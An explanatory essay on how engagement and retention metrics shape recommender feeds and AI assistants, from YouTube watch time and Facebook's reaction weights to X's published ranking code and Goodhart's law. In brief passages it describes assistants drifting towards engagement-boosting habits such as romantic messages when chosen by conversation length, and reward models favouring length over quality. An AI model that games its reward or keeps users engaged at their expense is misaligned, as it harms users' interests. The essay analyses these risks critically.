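# How success metrics shape what recommenders and AI assistants do to their users

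## From business goal to system behaviour

A recommender system is a program that chooses which few items from a large pool a particular person will see. Examples include the Facebook feed, the YouTube home page, and the row of "similar items" under a product in an online shop. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude writes a new reply to each request a person types, using a large language model (a program that has learned to produce text from a great deal of existing text). Both kinds of product now have very large audiences, and ChatGPT alone had more than a billion weekly users by August 2026, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

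A company that builds a recommender or an AI assistant has to decide what counts as working well. It usually does so by choosing a success metric, a number that a team treats as showing how well its product is doing. Many success metrics measure engagement, which means use of the product, such as clicks, likes, replies, messages sent or minutes spent. Others measure retention, the share of users who come back within a set period such as a day, a week or a month. These metrics affect how the product behaves, because teams train systems to raise them and release the versions that score best.

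### The chain, step by step

Suppose a company earns money from advertisements in a free app that suggests ways to spend an evening. The app and its numbers are invented, but the practices they illustrate are real.

The business goal is advertising revenue. That goal is too broad to guide daily work, so the executives adopt the total minutes people spend in the app as a company-wide metric. They reason that more minutes leave room for more ads. Real companies make similar choices. *GoalRank* (2025), which reports a test on a short-video platform with over half a billion daily users, describes "App Stay Time" as a key indicator of overall engagement.

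But total minutes also depend on holidays, weather and marketing, which the engineers who work on suggestions don't control. Their team target is instead to raise the minutes that follow each suggestion by 2% this quarter. Netflix has a real version of this problem. Jannach and Jugovac (2019) reviewed published field tests in *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* and noted that so few Netflix subscribers cancel that it is hard to trace a change in cancellations to a change in the recommender. Netflix tracks both engagement and retention in its tests, assuming that the two move together.

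That assumption makes engagement a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure. The engineers at the invented app would like to suggest evenings that people enjoy, but the app's logs record minutes rather than enjoyment, so they use minutes as the measure. They also use minutes as a proxy for revenue, which is much safer. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) points out that a restaurant at least knows the nutritional content of what it serves, whereas an online platform typically cannot observe how much people benefit from its content. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) warned of a potentially large gap between engagement signals and any notion of value worth pursuing. Companies do refine their proxies. Jannach and Jugovac describe how YouTube counted a click on a recommendation only if the viewer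 went on to watch a certain fraction of the video. That filters out some misleading titles, but it still measures only watching.

Next, the engineers turn the proxy into a training objective, the quantity they adjust a model to predict or increase. According to *Bonsai* (2025), most social media platforms train models to estimate how likely a user is to click on, watch or comment on a post, and order the feed mainly by those estimates. *Recommended Selves* (2026) treats a weighted sum of such predictions as the core of a social media ranking algorithm. The invented app has a simpler objective, which is to predict how many minutes the user will spend in the app after each suggestion.

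The system's output is an ordered list. Say it has two candidates for one user on a free evening. The first is a video series, which would keep her in the app for 40 minutes, with a 40% chance that she finds it worthwhile. The other is a local walking group. Reading about the group takes 2 minutes in the app, there is a 25% chance that she goes, the walk lasts 120 minutes, and 90% of those who go find it worthwhile. Ranked by minutes in the app, the video wins by 40 to 2. Ranked by expected worthwhile minutes anywhere, the order flips:

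- Video series: 40 × 0.40 = 16 worthwhile minutes
- Walking group: 0.25 × 120 × 0.90 = 27 worthwhile minutes

The walk stays ahead even if most people wouldn't go, as long as the chance of going is above about 15%. The 40 and the 2 are in the app's logs, but to get the 27, someone has to find out whether she went, how long she stayed and what she thought of it. The comparison also counts a minute of walking as equal to a minute of video, which one could dispute.

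The user sees the video at the top of the screen, probably watches it, and may never scroll down to the walk. The system logs her 40 minutes of viewing and uses them in the next round of training. Few people see the walk, so it generates few records, and those show two minutes of reading before the user closes the app. Both of the model's predictions are correct, and nothing in the loop would alert the engineers to a problem, because the system is doing well on the measure they chose.

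*Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) describes the same loop in general terms. Data from people's interactions updates the predictive models, which then determine what people see. The paper adds that producers and consumers both adjust their behaviour to further their own goals. If a platform rewards minutes watched, producers will presumably make more 40-minute series over time, giving the platform more of them to recommend.

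For an assistant, the chain differs mainly in the middle. The assistant generates outputs rather than sorting existing items, and its training can use a reward signal, which is a score for each output that makes similar outputs more or less likely. The company still has to decide what earns a high score, and users' messages and ratings can still be used as new data.

### Training and launch

A success metric can enter this chain in training, where it shapes what a model produces, and at launch, where the company uses it to choose among finished versions. Companies usually make that choice with an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users a new version and compares them with users of the old one. The launch metric is the result that the company uses to decide whether to release the change. A team may also set guardrail metrics, which must not get worse even if the launch metric improves.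 The invented app's company might release any version that raises minutes, as long as the number of people deleting the app doesn't rise.

*Clicks Versus Conversion* (Weiss, Rosenbach and Eggenberger, 2025) reports a field test of three versions of the "similar items" row at the Swiss online retailer Digitec Galaxus. All three used the same type of model, the same product features and three million training examples. Only the training objective differed: one model learned to predict clicks, another additions to the shopping cart, and the third completed orders. For twelve days in spring 2025, the shop randomly showed visitors one of the three versions or a baseline that sorted products by similarity without a ranking model.

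The order-trained model raised the value of goods sold by more than five times as much as the click-trained model did, but it lost a small but statistically significant share of clicks. Even the click-trained model did not raise clicks, which the paper attributes to a baseline that already captured click patterns well. Switching the objective takes a few lines of code, according to the paper.

Weiss and colleagues' main business metric was the value of goods sold, which none of the three models had been trained to predict. If the shop had judged the same models on clicks, the order-trained one would have lost to the baseline, which had no ranking model, and customers would have seen a different row of products. Weiss and colleagues also want such results balanced against "health metrics" such as novelty, which would serve as guardrails. They found that all the versions led customers to unfamiliar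 products at similar rates. Earlier tests at the company also favoured orders over clicks as an objective, but twelve days at one retailer can't establish that this holds everywhere, and they don't claim it does. The mechanism, choosing among models by a metric that none of them was trained on, doesn't depend on the retailer.

Selection of this kind can shape behaviour that nobody planned. Suppose a company trains five versions of an assistant, none of them on conversation length, and they happen to differ in how often they end a reply with a question. If questions keep people typing, and the company releases the version with the longest conversations, it will tend to release the one that asks the most questions. If this happens repeatedly over a year of updates, with some new variation each time, the habit grows without ever appearing in a training objective. More harmful traits could spread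 in the same way. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that, in the logs it examined, messages with romantic interest were associated with conversations continuing more than twice as long. This is only a correlation, but selection for conversation length could favour such messages.

Jannach and Jugovac retell a case from Microsoft's search engine Bing, where executives had made Bing's share of all search queries one of their long-term criteria. During one test, a bug badly degraded the results, and the number of distinct queries per user went up because people had to search again to find what they wanted. If launch decisions had depended only on queries per user, Bing would have released the bug.

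The short-video platform in *GoalRank* split its users into eight groups of tens of millions each and ran every comparison for at least 14 days, measuring app stay time, watch time, number of views and similar rates. The walking group cannot win on measures like those. The invented app's engineers could retrain their model on worthwhile minutes so that it puts the walk first, but the A/B test would then show that the new version reduced use by up to 38 minutes for each such suggestion. The company would keep the old version, so improving the training objective achieves little unless the launch metric changes too.

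### What the source of revenue favours

How a company earns its money influences which metrics its executives choose. De Biasio, Navarin and Jannach (2023) outline the usual pattern in *Economic Recommender Systems*. A shop that earns from transactions, such as Walmart, may want to shift customers towards more profitable items. A service that sells advertising, such as YouTube, may want more clicks, because clicks correlate with ad views. A subscription service, such as Netflix, may want more engagement, because engagement correlates with retention.

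Advertising is the most obvious reason for a platform to keep people using it. *Engagement Maximization* (2022) presents a theoretical model of a free platform that shows content in sequence to a user who can leave at any moment. The platform does poorly if it offers the most useful content immediately, because a satisfied user may leave before seeing many ads. The modelled platform has unlimited data and computing power, so this is a limiting case.

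The system's incentives also depend on what advertisers pay for. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* describes how advertisers can buy views, or aim for clicks or conversions (a purchase or another action the advertiser wants). Payment per view rewards time on screen. A campaign aimed at conversions rewards reaching people when they are about to buy, which a short conversation may do sooner than a long one. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* argues for advertising on roughly these grounds, saying that relevant options have value to people who are close to a decision.

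Commissions can reverse the incentive. If ads in the invented app bring in one cent a minute, the video earns 40 cents and the walk earns 2. If the walking group's organisers also pay the app $2 for everyone who turns up, the walk earns 52 cents on average (a quarter of $2, plus the 2 cents from ads), and the company has a reason to find out who went. It also has a reason to prefer the organiser who pays most over the one with the best route. De Biasio and colleagues warn that recommendations biased too strongly towards profitable items can damage trust and drive customers away. That risk puts some limit on how far the company can favour profit, though the effect may be slow.

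Subscriptions look safer because a flat fee brings in the same amount however long a member stays. But companies tend to assume that people who rarely use a service will cancel it, so they use return visits as a proxy for renewal. OpenAI wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, and expects that people will subscribe if ChatGPT helps them. In an interview for BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026), Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of product, was asked to divide 100 points among his metrics. He put all of them on long-term retention, meaning whether enough people come back in three months, and said that revenue follows from that. OpenAI's *Measuring impact and ROI* (2025) advises organisations that buy ChatGPT for their staff to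 look first at adoption, which includes figures such as active users, frequency of use and number of messages.

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argued that even ads placed outside the assistant's replies would create an incentive to increase how long users stay and how often they return. Anthropic makes Claude, sells subscriptions and enterprise contracts, and was promoting its own ad-free product, so its argument deserves somewhat less weight. The point about return visits also applies to subscriptions, since OpenAI was already tracking those visits in August 2025, five months before it announced its test of ads.

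Many companies have several sources of income, which creates conflicting incentives within a single product. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) models the choice of whether to include an ad in each reply. A reply with an ad earns money immediately but lowers engagement. A reply without one uses computing power but builds the engagement that later brings retention and paid subscriptions. In that model, even a company that wants ad revenue has a reason to leave ads out of some replies.

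OpenAI is now in this mixed position. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), which announced the ad test for the free tier and the cheapest paid one, promised that "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." By the end of August 2026, OpenAI put its ad revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, in addition to its revenue from subscriptions, enterprise sales and developer fees. Outsiders can't verify the promise from a blog post, but they can see some of the pressure on it. Digiday's *Why OpenAI’s ad business is still a work in progress* reported estimates from the analytics firm Apptopia that daily time per active user fell from 25.2 to 20.6 minutes between 2 March and 11 May. Digiday found no direct link between the ads and the decline, but treated the decline as a poor sign for a company trying to build an ad business. OpenAI had written the previous summer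 that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked.

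## How a feed's scoring formula carries out the chosen goal

Once a company has chosen what to reward, its feed has to turn that choice into an order of posts, afresh for every user. Most large social feeds do it with a ranking score. The system gives each candidate post a number and puts the posts with the highest numbers at the top. The core of the calculation fits on one line:

score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + … + (wₙ × pₙ)

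Each p is the predicted probability that this user will take a certain action on the post, such as liking, replying to or sharing it. Each w is a weight, the number of points the company assigns to that action. Staff set the weights and can change them without retraining the model that makes the predictions.

A hypothetical feed has two posts to rank for one user. It predicts only likes and replies, and a like is worth 1 point.

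| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply is worth 2 | Score if a reply is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| A complaint about a new tax | 5% | 4% | 0.13 | 0.45 |

The last two columns use the same posts, user and predictions. Raising the value of a reply above 5 points is enough to put the tax complaint on top. Only the ratio between the weights affects the order here, because doubling both would double every score.

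A company builds its goal into this formula by choosing which actions the model predicts and how much weight each one gets. An action the model doesn't predict adds nothing to the score, like the walk in the invented evening app. The formula also has no term for motive, so a reply that thanks the author counts the same as one that insults him, unless someone builds a separate prediction for each.

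### Watch time at YouTube

YouTube once judged its recommendations largely by views, which count the same whether the viewer leaves after ten seconds or stays to the end. In 2012 the company switched to watch time. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a ranking model built for that goal. The model uses logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no event, modified to predict expected watch time instead of the probability of a click.

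Every time YouTube shows someone a video, the system records a training example, either clicked or not clicked. Ordinary logistic regression counts each example once. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* describes a modified version in which an unclicked example still counts once, but a clicked example counts in proportion to the time the person spent watching.

Logistic regression works with odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose YouTube shows a video N times to similar people, k of them click, and they watch for T₁, T₂, … Tₖ seconds. The odds that the model learns are then the weighted clicks divided by the non-clicks:

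learned odds = (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₖ) / (N − k)

The average watch time per showing, which is the quantity YouTube wanted, has the same numerator:

expected watch time = (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₖ) / N

The first is N / (N − k) times the second. When few people click, N − k is nearly N, so the two are almost equal.

Suppose YouTube shows a bicycle repair tutorial 1,000 times, and 20 people click and watch for an average of 300 seconds. The learned odds are the 6,000 seconds watched divided by the 980 showings without a click, or 6.12, while the true average is 6.00 seconds per showing. A second video, with a shocking title and little substance, gets 60 clicks of 30 seconds each from 1,000 showings, so its learned odds are 1,800 / 940, or 1.91. Ranking by clicks would put the second video first by three to one, but ranking by watch time puts the tutorial first by about the same margin. The approximation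 becomes inaccurate when clicks are common. If half of all showings lead to a click, the learned odds are twice the true watch time per showing.

*Notes of YouTube Recommendation 2016* (2020) says the original paper does not make clear why the method works, and derives the same result in a different way. Weighting the clicked examples multiplies the ordinary odds by roughly the watch time.

YouTube's method resembles the weighted sum, but it has only one action, a click, weighted by how long people tend to watch afterwards. That weight comes from the logs, so nobody has to argue over whether a click should be worth 3 points or 5. But somebody still decided to count time, and that decision affects which videos rank higher. If two videos attract clicks equally often, a two-hour film that people abandon halfway scores six times as high as a ten-minute lesson that they watch to the end. Time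 spent waiting for a video to get to the point also counts as much as time spent absorbed in it.

The paper describes YouTube's system in 2016. It shows how a watch-time goal can be built into a formula, but not how YouTube ranks videos today.

### Facebook's points for conversation

In January 2018 Facebook tried to move away from this kind of goal. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, announced that product managers would now aim to help people interact with friends and family instead of helping them find relevant content. He cited research suggesting that passively watching video did less for people's well-being than contact with others, and wrote that he expected time on Facebook to fall. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a second motive in internal documents obtained by the *Wall Street Journal*. Comments, likes and reshares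 had declined through 2017, people had been writing fewer posts for years, and staff feared that users might eventually stop using the site.

Staff then had to quickly express "meaningful" as a set of numbers. A CNN report carried by KEYT quotes a question in an internal note about how research could set the weight of a like relative to that of a comment "in a little over one month". Staff surveyed tens of thousands of users, analyzed usage data, and used a fair amount of trial and error to arrive at the weights.

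Facebook named its new success metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned 1 point. A reaction emoji, a reshare without added text or a reply to an invitation earned 5. A significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Facebook organised the News Feed to maximise MSI.

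Facebook used these points to judge the change, and they need not match the weights in the ranking formula. For reactions, they did match. In *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported that from 2017 the ranking algorithm treated an emoji reaction as worth five likes. According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook reasoned that picking an emoji takes a step beyond a single tap and so shows that the post made a greater emotional impression.

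The extra step of choosing an emoji reaction instead of a like probably indicates stronger feeling, but the feeling can be disgust. Zuckerberg had encouraged people to use the angry face on posts they didn't like, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. When users took his advice, the formula treated their reaction as a request for more such posts and gave it five times the weight of a like.

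The change worked by the company's own measures. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed, and tests in August 2018 showed that the number of daily users had mostly improved. One memo reported that users found content from close connections more meaningful than content from distant acquaintances. But many of the users Facebook's data scientists surveyed that summer felt that their feeds had got worse. Company researchers blamed the heavy weight given to reshares, in which they found misinformation and violent content "inordinately prevalent". A separate 2019 report, which Nieman Lab describes, found that the change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns, and that the angry reaction dominated many pages.

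Part of this came from the feed choosing differently among the same posts, and the rest came from people who wrote posts for a living and noticed what was doing well. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook about a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with one another about race. If every comment counted as significant, the comments alone earned as many points as 480,000 likes, before multipliers. Peretti wrote that BuzzFeed's news videos and articles about animals struggled to get attention, and that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform."

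Peretti had a grievance, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018 from the previous six months, while Topix, a site known for local forums, lost 53%. Political parties had less reason to invent what they told Facebook's researchers, because it reflected badly on them. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative, explicitly because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They claimed they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works." Researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform.

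All of this is testimony, with no comparison group. Hagey and Horwitz also cite the firm Constella Intelligence, which counted a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages over fifteen months. But that period followed the 2017 clashes over Catalan separatism, which would have raised tempers under any formula. I put more weight on the incentive, because a party can respond to the formula without seeing it, by watching which of its own posts spread widely.

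Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is true, but staff had made a narrower claim in their memos, that the formula rewarded anger and that publishers and parties had adjusted to it. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to conceding this. He said that any optimisation will get exploited in some ways, and that the company had an integrity team to find those ways and limit them.

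That team had been asking for changes to the formula, including to "downstream MSI", a term that raised a post's score if people further along a chain of reshares were also likely to comment on it or share it. Facebook reduced this term for civic and health content in spring 2020, after early tests showed that doing so curbed false content, but Zuckerberg didn't want to extend the cut if it lowered engagement. The reaction weights took longer to change. The Hill reports that staff proposed lowering them in 2019 and that the company dropped the idea at the last moment. In 2020 it cut the weight of an emoji reaction to one and a half likes. Later it set the weight of the angry face to zero, which had no effect on engagement, according to *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a short blog summary of Merrill and Oremus's article. If that is right, the extra points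 for anger were doing little for the business by the time Facebook removed them.

### What Twitter and X have published

Outsiders learned Facebook's weights through a leak, but Twitter (now X) published its own on 31 March 2023. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan found a standard system for predicting engagement, built around a weighted sum. He thought the weights were the most important part of the release because no major platform had published its formula before.

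The largest weights listed by Social Media Today were 75 points for a predicted reply that the tweet's author then engaged with, 13.5 for a predicted reply, and 10 for clicking into a conversation and staying at least two minutes. A retweet earned 1 point and a like 0.5. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, passes on an early reading in which a reply was worth 27 retweets instead of 13.5. The difference may come from an edit by Twitter, since Narayanan noted that the company had already updated the file once by the time he wrote.

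He approved of the high weight the formula gave to predicted negative feedback, such as a tap on "not interested", which let users improve their feeds by complaining. He also approved that the formula did not appear to predict whether someone would pause over a tweet while scrolling, because that signal tends to promote material that people can't help staring at.

Twitter's 2023 release left out most of what outsiders would need to check the algorithm's effects. Citing privacy, Twitter withheld the trained models and the data behind them, so nobody outside the company could find out why a particular tweet had reached a particular person. It also withheld the training code for the classifiers that detect most kinds of policy violation, even though these classifiers can quietly push a post down the feed. The weights were in a separate document because staff changed them too often to keep them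 in the code.

In January 2026, X published a new version of its algorithm's source code. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), it replaced hand-designed rules and features with a model built on the architecture of Grok, the language model from X's sister company xAI. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), several researchers said the release didn't help anyone trying to understand how X works. On 13 August 2026, X published a release 10 to 15 times the size, this time including the weights. According to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, X still held back the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, saying that spammers could exploit them.

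The three sets of published or leaked numbers are easier to compare if a like counts as 1 in each. The 2026 figures come from a later Social Media Today report. A dash means the reports give no figure.

| Action | Facebook's MSI metric, 2018 | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | – | – |
| Reshare or repost without comment | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Comment or reply | 30 if significant | 27 | 10 |
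| Reply that the author engages with | – | 150 | – |
| Copying the post's link | – | – | 40 |

Facebook's column lists points for things people did, while the other two columns list weights on predictions. With these weights, an action's contribution to the score also depends on how likely the action is. If X's model gives a user a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.1% chance of copying its link, then at X's actual weights of 0.5 and 20, the like adds 0.05 to the score and copying the link adds only 0.02. People often misread such weights. Social Media Today, for example, concluded from the August numbers that the algorithm mainly drives shares.

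The same mistake produced a claim that one report cancels 468 likes, since X's weight is −234 for a report and 0.5 for a like. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose writer used AI to trace the August code, explains that the formula uses the chance that this viewer will report the post, not the number of reports it has received. That chance is usually tiny, so the weight has to be very large to have any effect. A post that one person would report can still rank high for somebody else.

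X's model now makes about sixty predictions per post, and one of them is the kind that Narayanan had been glad not to find. Each predicted second of looking at a post adds 0.004. By raw arithmetic, a 10-second look adds 0.04, almost as much as that 10% chance of a like. (Whether the live system's predictions have those proportions is another matter.)

The August code also makes several adjustments after the sum. X multiplies the score of a second post by the same author by 0.625 and a third by 0.4375, with a minimum multiplier of 0.25, so that one prolific account can't fill the feed. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep three quarters of their score. One little-seen post from a small account can move up to around fifteenth place. A further step spreads out similar posts. These rules are preferences about the feed as a whole, not predictions of engagement with a particular post.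 They are written in by hand because a sum calculated separately for each post can't express them.

In one documented change to its scoring sum, X raises the weight of a predicted reply to an original post from 5 to 20 when the user and the poster follow each other. The change helps only friends whose posts the user seems likely to answer, so it rewards conversation more than friendship. Facebook tried something similar in 2018 with its multipliers.

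Outsiders can now do more with the code than in 2023. In a TechCrunch interview quoted on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said that people can run some of the systems themselves, including the ranker. They still can't confirm from a public repository that the live service uses the same settings, or tell from a weight how many people a post will reach. Narayanan made this second point about paying subscribers, whose tweets had their scores multiplied by two to four in 2023. Their reach could have grown by less or more than that, because users react to what they see and the system reacts to them. Measuring the effect takes an experiment, or at least a look at real feeds.

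### Checking the feed against what users say they want

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied Twitter's ranking in February 2023, a few weeks before the company released its code. They recruited 806 US users through an online platform for paid research tasks. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person and hid them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They then mixed the two sets in random order and asked the person about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

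The chronological tweets are a baseline for what people get from their own choice of whom to follow. The table gives the difference between the ranked tweets and that baseline in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much answers vary. Researchers often call 0.2 SD a small effect and 0.5 SD a medium one.

| Survey question | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the tweet's author | +0.47 |
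| The same, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| The same, political tweets only | −0.18 |

One of the team's preregistered hypotheses failed. They had expected the ranked tweets to leave readers happier and less angry. They reasoned that companies test their rankings for retention and that people come back to things that cheer them up. Readers did report slightly more happiness (0.12 SD), but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

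The last two rows matter most for the formula. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one, which is usually taken to mean that they prefer it. When asked about individual tweets, people only slightly preferred the ranked feed's, and they liked its political tweets less than the chronological feed's. The study can't rule out that people give respectable answers in a survey and then enjoy the quarrels anyway. It does show that the ranking wasn't giving people more of the political content they would pick on reflection, although defenders of engagement ranking would have hoped it was.

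Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and others surveyed 715 X users on 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism, and compared the answers with the posts in their feeds. X was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that agreed with them. The researchers attribute this to people responding more to content they disagree with, which the system counts as a sign of interest.

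One remedy is to rank tweets by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this with answers they had already collected. They gave each tweet 1 point if the person wanted it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want it, then kept the top ten of the roughly twenty tweets per person. The resulting feed was happier than Twitter's and less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and hostile.

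But the new feed was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side, and less hostile because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side, which people had voted to keep, stayed about as common as before. Readers' feelings about either side after seeing the new feed did not differ significantly from their feelings after seeing Twitter's. Epstein similarly worries that a browser extension his team built to reorder feeds by users' stated values could end up echoing personal tastes.

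Many tweets had tied scores, and the first version of the feed broke ties at random. When Milli and colleagues instead broke them in favour of tweets without hostility towards an out-group, the feed contained much less of that hostility and didn't tilt further towards the reader's own side. The pool was only about twenty tweets per person, half of them already chosen for engagement, so it may have held few civil posts from the other side. A platform has far more posts to choose from and might do better.

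The sample was younger than Twitter's user base and leaned further towards the Democratic Party. The audit also measured each feed at a single moment, so it is uncertain whether the effects last. Guess and colleagues (2023) measured political hostility among Facebook and Instagram users between two weeks and three months into an experiment with the platforms' ranking algorithms, and found no significant effect. But that experiment changed only some users' feeds, and publishers and parties kept writing for the feeds everyone else saw. The Twitter audit also could not measure how the formula changes what people write. If people on Twitter had already learned to write for the formula, as the Polish party did on Facebook, their posts also appeared in the chronological feed, and the comparison understates the formula's effect.

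## Why more use can mean less benefit

People spent more time on Twitter with its ranked feed, but they barely preferred its tweets to those in a chronological feed. Goodhart's law offers a general explanation for gaps like this. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, a team might notice that people who watch longer also enjoy the service more, start pushing watch time up, and find that enjoyment no longer rises with it.

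### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide the law into four mechanisms, which often occur together.

The "regressional" variant of Goodhart's law requires only an imperfect measurement. A recommender that picks the ten videos with the highest predicted watch time out of thousands will pick some good ones and some whose predictions are high by accident, perhaps because a few people fell asleep with the app running.

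The "extremal" variant appears when a team pushes a metric far beyond the range in which anyone has checked it. A music app may find that people who listen for 40 minutes a day are happier with it than people who listen for ten. The team can infer little from this about people who listen for five hours. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal variant as harder to foresee than the regressional one because behaviour can change sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

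In the "causal" variant, the proxy is correlated with the value but does not cause it, so raising the proxy directly does not increase the value. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example for assistants. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers run longer. A reward model, a program that scores an assistant's answers during training, could then learn to favour length itself, and the assistant would learn to write longer answers that are no better.

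The "adversarial" variant involves other people with their own aims, such as the publishers and parties that wrote angrier posts after Facebook's 2018 change. Manheim and Garrabrant call one version the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story from colonial India in which the British offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them. A video maker who stretches a ten-minute lesson to twenty minutes because watch time earns money does much the same.

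### What measurement error does by itself

The regressional variant is simple enough to calculate. Suppose each item has a true value to the user, and its score is that value plus an unrelated error. Both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero. For items with a score of m, the average true value is:

expected value = m × var(value) / (var(value) + var(error))

Here "var" is the variance, a measure of spread. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so an item that scores 3 has an expected value of only 1.5, and users will find it worse than its score suggested. It is still a better choice than an item that scores 2, whose expected value is 1.

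Manheim and Garrabrant say that this effect occurs with any metric that isn't exact. But a team that knows the two variances can correct for it with the formula above, which applies Bayes' rule. The correction changes the order only if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose the error variance for tutorials is a quarter of the variance in value, while for gossip clips the two are equal. Ranking by raw score then puts a gossip clip that scores 3 above a tutorial that scores 2.5, although the clip's expected value is 1.5 and the tutorial's is 2.0.

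A higher score becomes a sign of lower value only if the errors are distributed differently. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of value and error and finds only a very weak effect when the errors are normally distributed. But if very large errors are common enough compared with very large values, the correlation between score and value turns negative among the top-scoring items.

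In a crude example, 1,000 items have values spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Each item's score equals its value, except that one item has a shocking title that adds 8 points to its score. Items that score above 2 are worth about 2.3 on average, because nearly all of them have accurate scores. If the cut-off rises to 6, only the item with the shocking title is left, and on average it is worth no more than an item picked at random. A recommender that shows a person ten items out of millions uses a very high cut-off.

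Even a perfectly accurate metric can do harm if it leaves something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models a feed whose total worth is the sum of four qualities: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being. Attention and screen space are limited, so the model forces a trade-off by capping the sum of the four squares at 100. Ad revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and community well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only ad revenue and engagement quality in their metric.

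Suppose the feed begins with all its capacity in diversity and well-being, at about 7.1 each, for a total of 14.1. As the designers push their metric up, the feed reaches a balanced point with 5 of each quality and a total of 20, the highest possible. If they keep going, they end with 7.1 each for revenue and engagement quality, nothing for the other two, and a total of 14.1 again. Their metric rises throughout, from 0 to 10 to 14.1. Because the first half of the work does real good, the team would have sound evidence that the metric was working until the point where raising it further began to lower the total.

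### When impulse and considered preference differ

The problems described so far come from faulty measurement. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan describe one that comes from the user instead. Their example is a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, but she may be hoping that somebody will move it out of reach.

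The model gives each user two sets of preferences, one impulsive and one considered. If an item appeals to her impulsive preferences, she goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, her considered preferences determine whether she stays. They also determine whether she opens the app in the first place. The model measures her benefit by her considered preferences alone.

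Four numbers describe a session:

- v is the average value of an item while she still wants more.
- W is the value of what she would otherwise do in that time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that she still wants another.
- p is the chance that an item's pull carries her on to the next one regardless. Kleinberg and his co-authors call this "moreishness".

A session then has two parts. In the part she wants, she sees 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that she has had enough, but she still sees another p/(1 − p) items on average before impulse lets go, and each of those costs her W. Adding the two parts gives:

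session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

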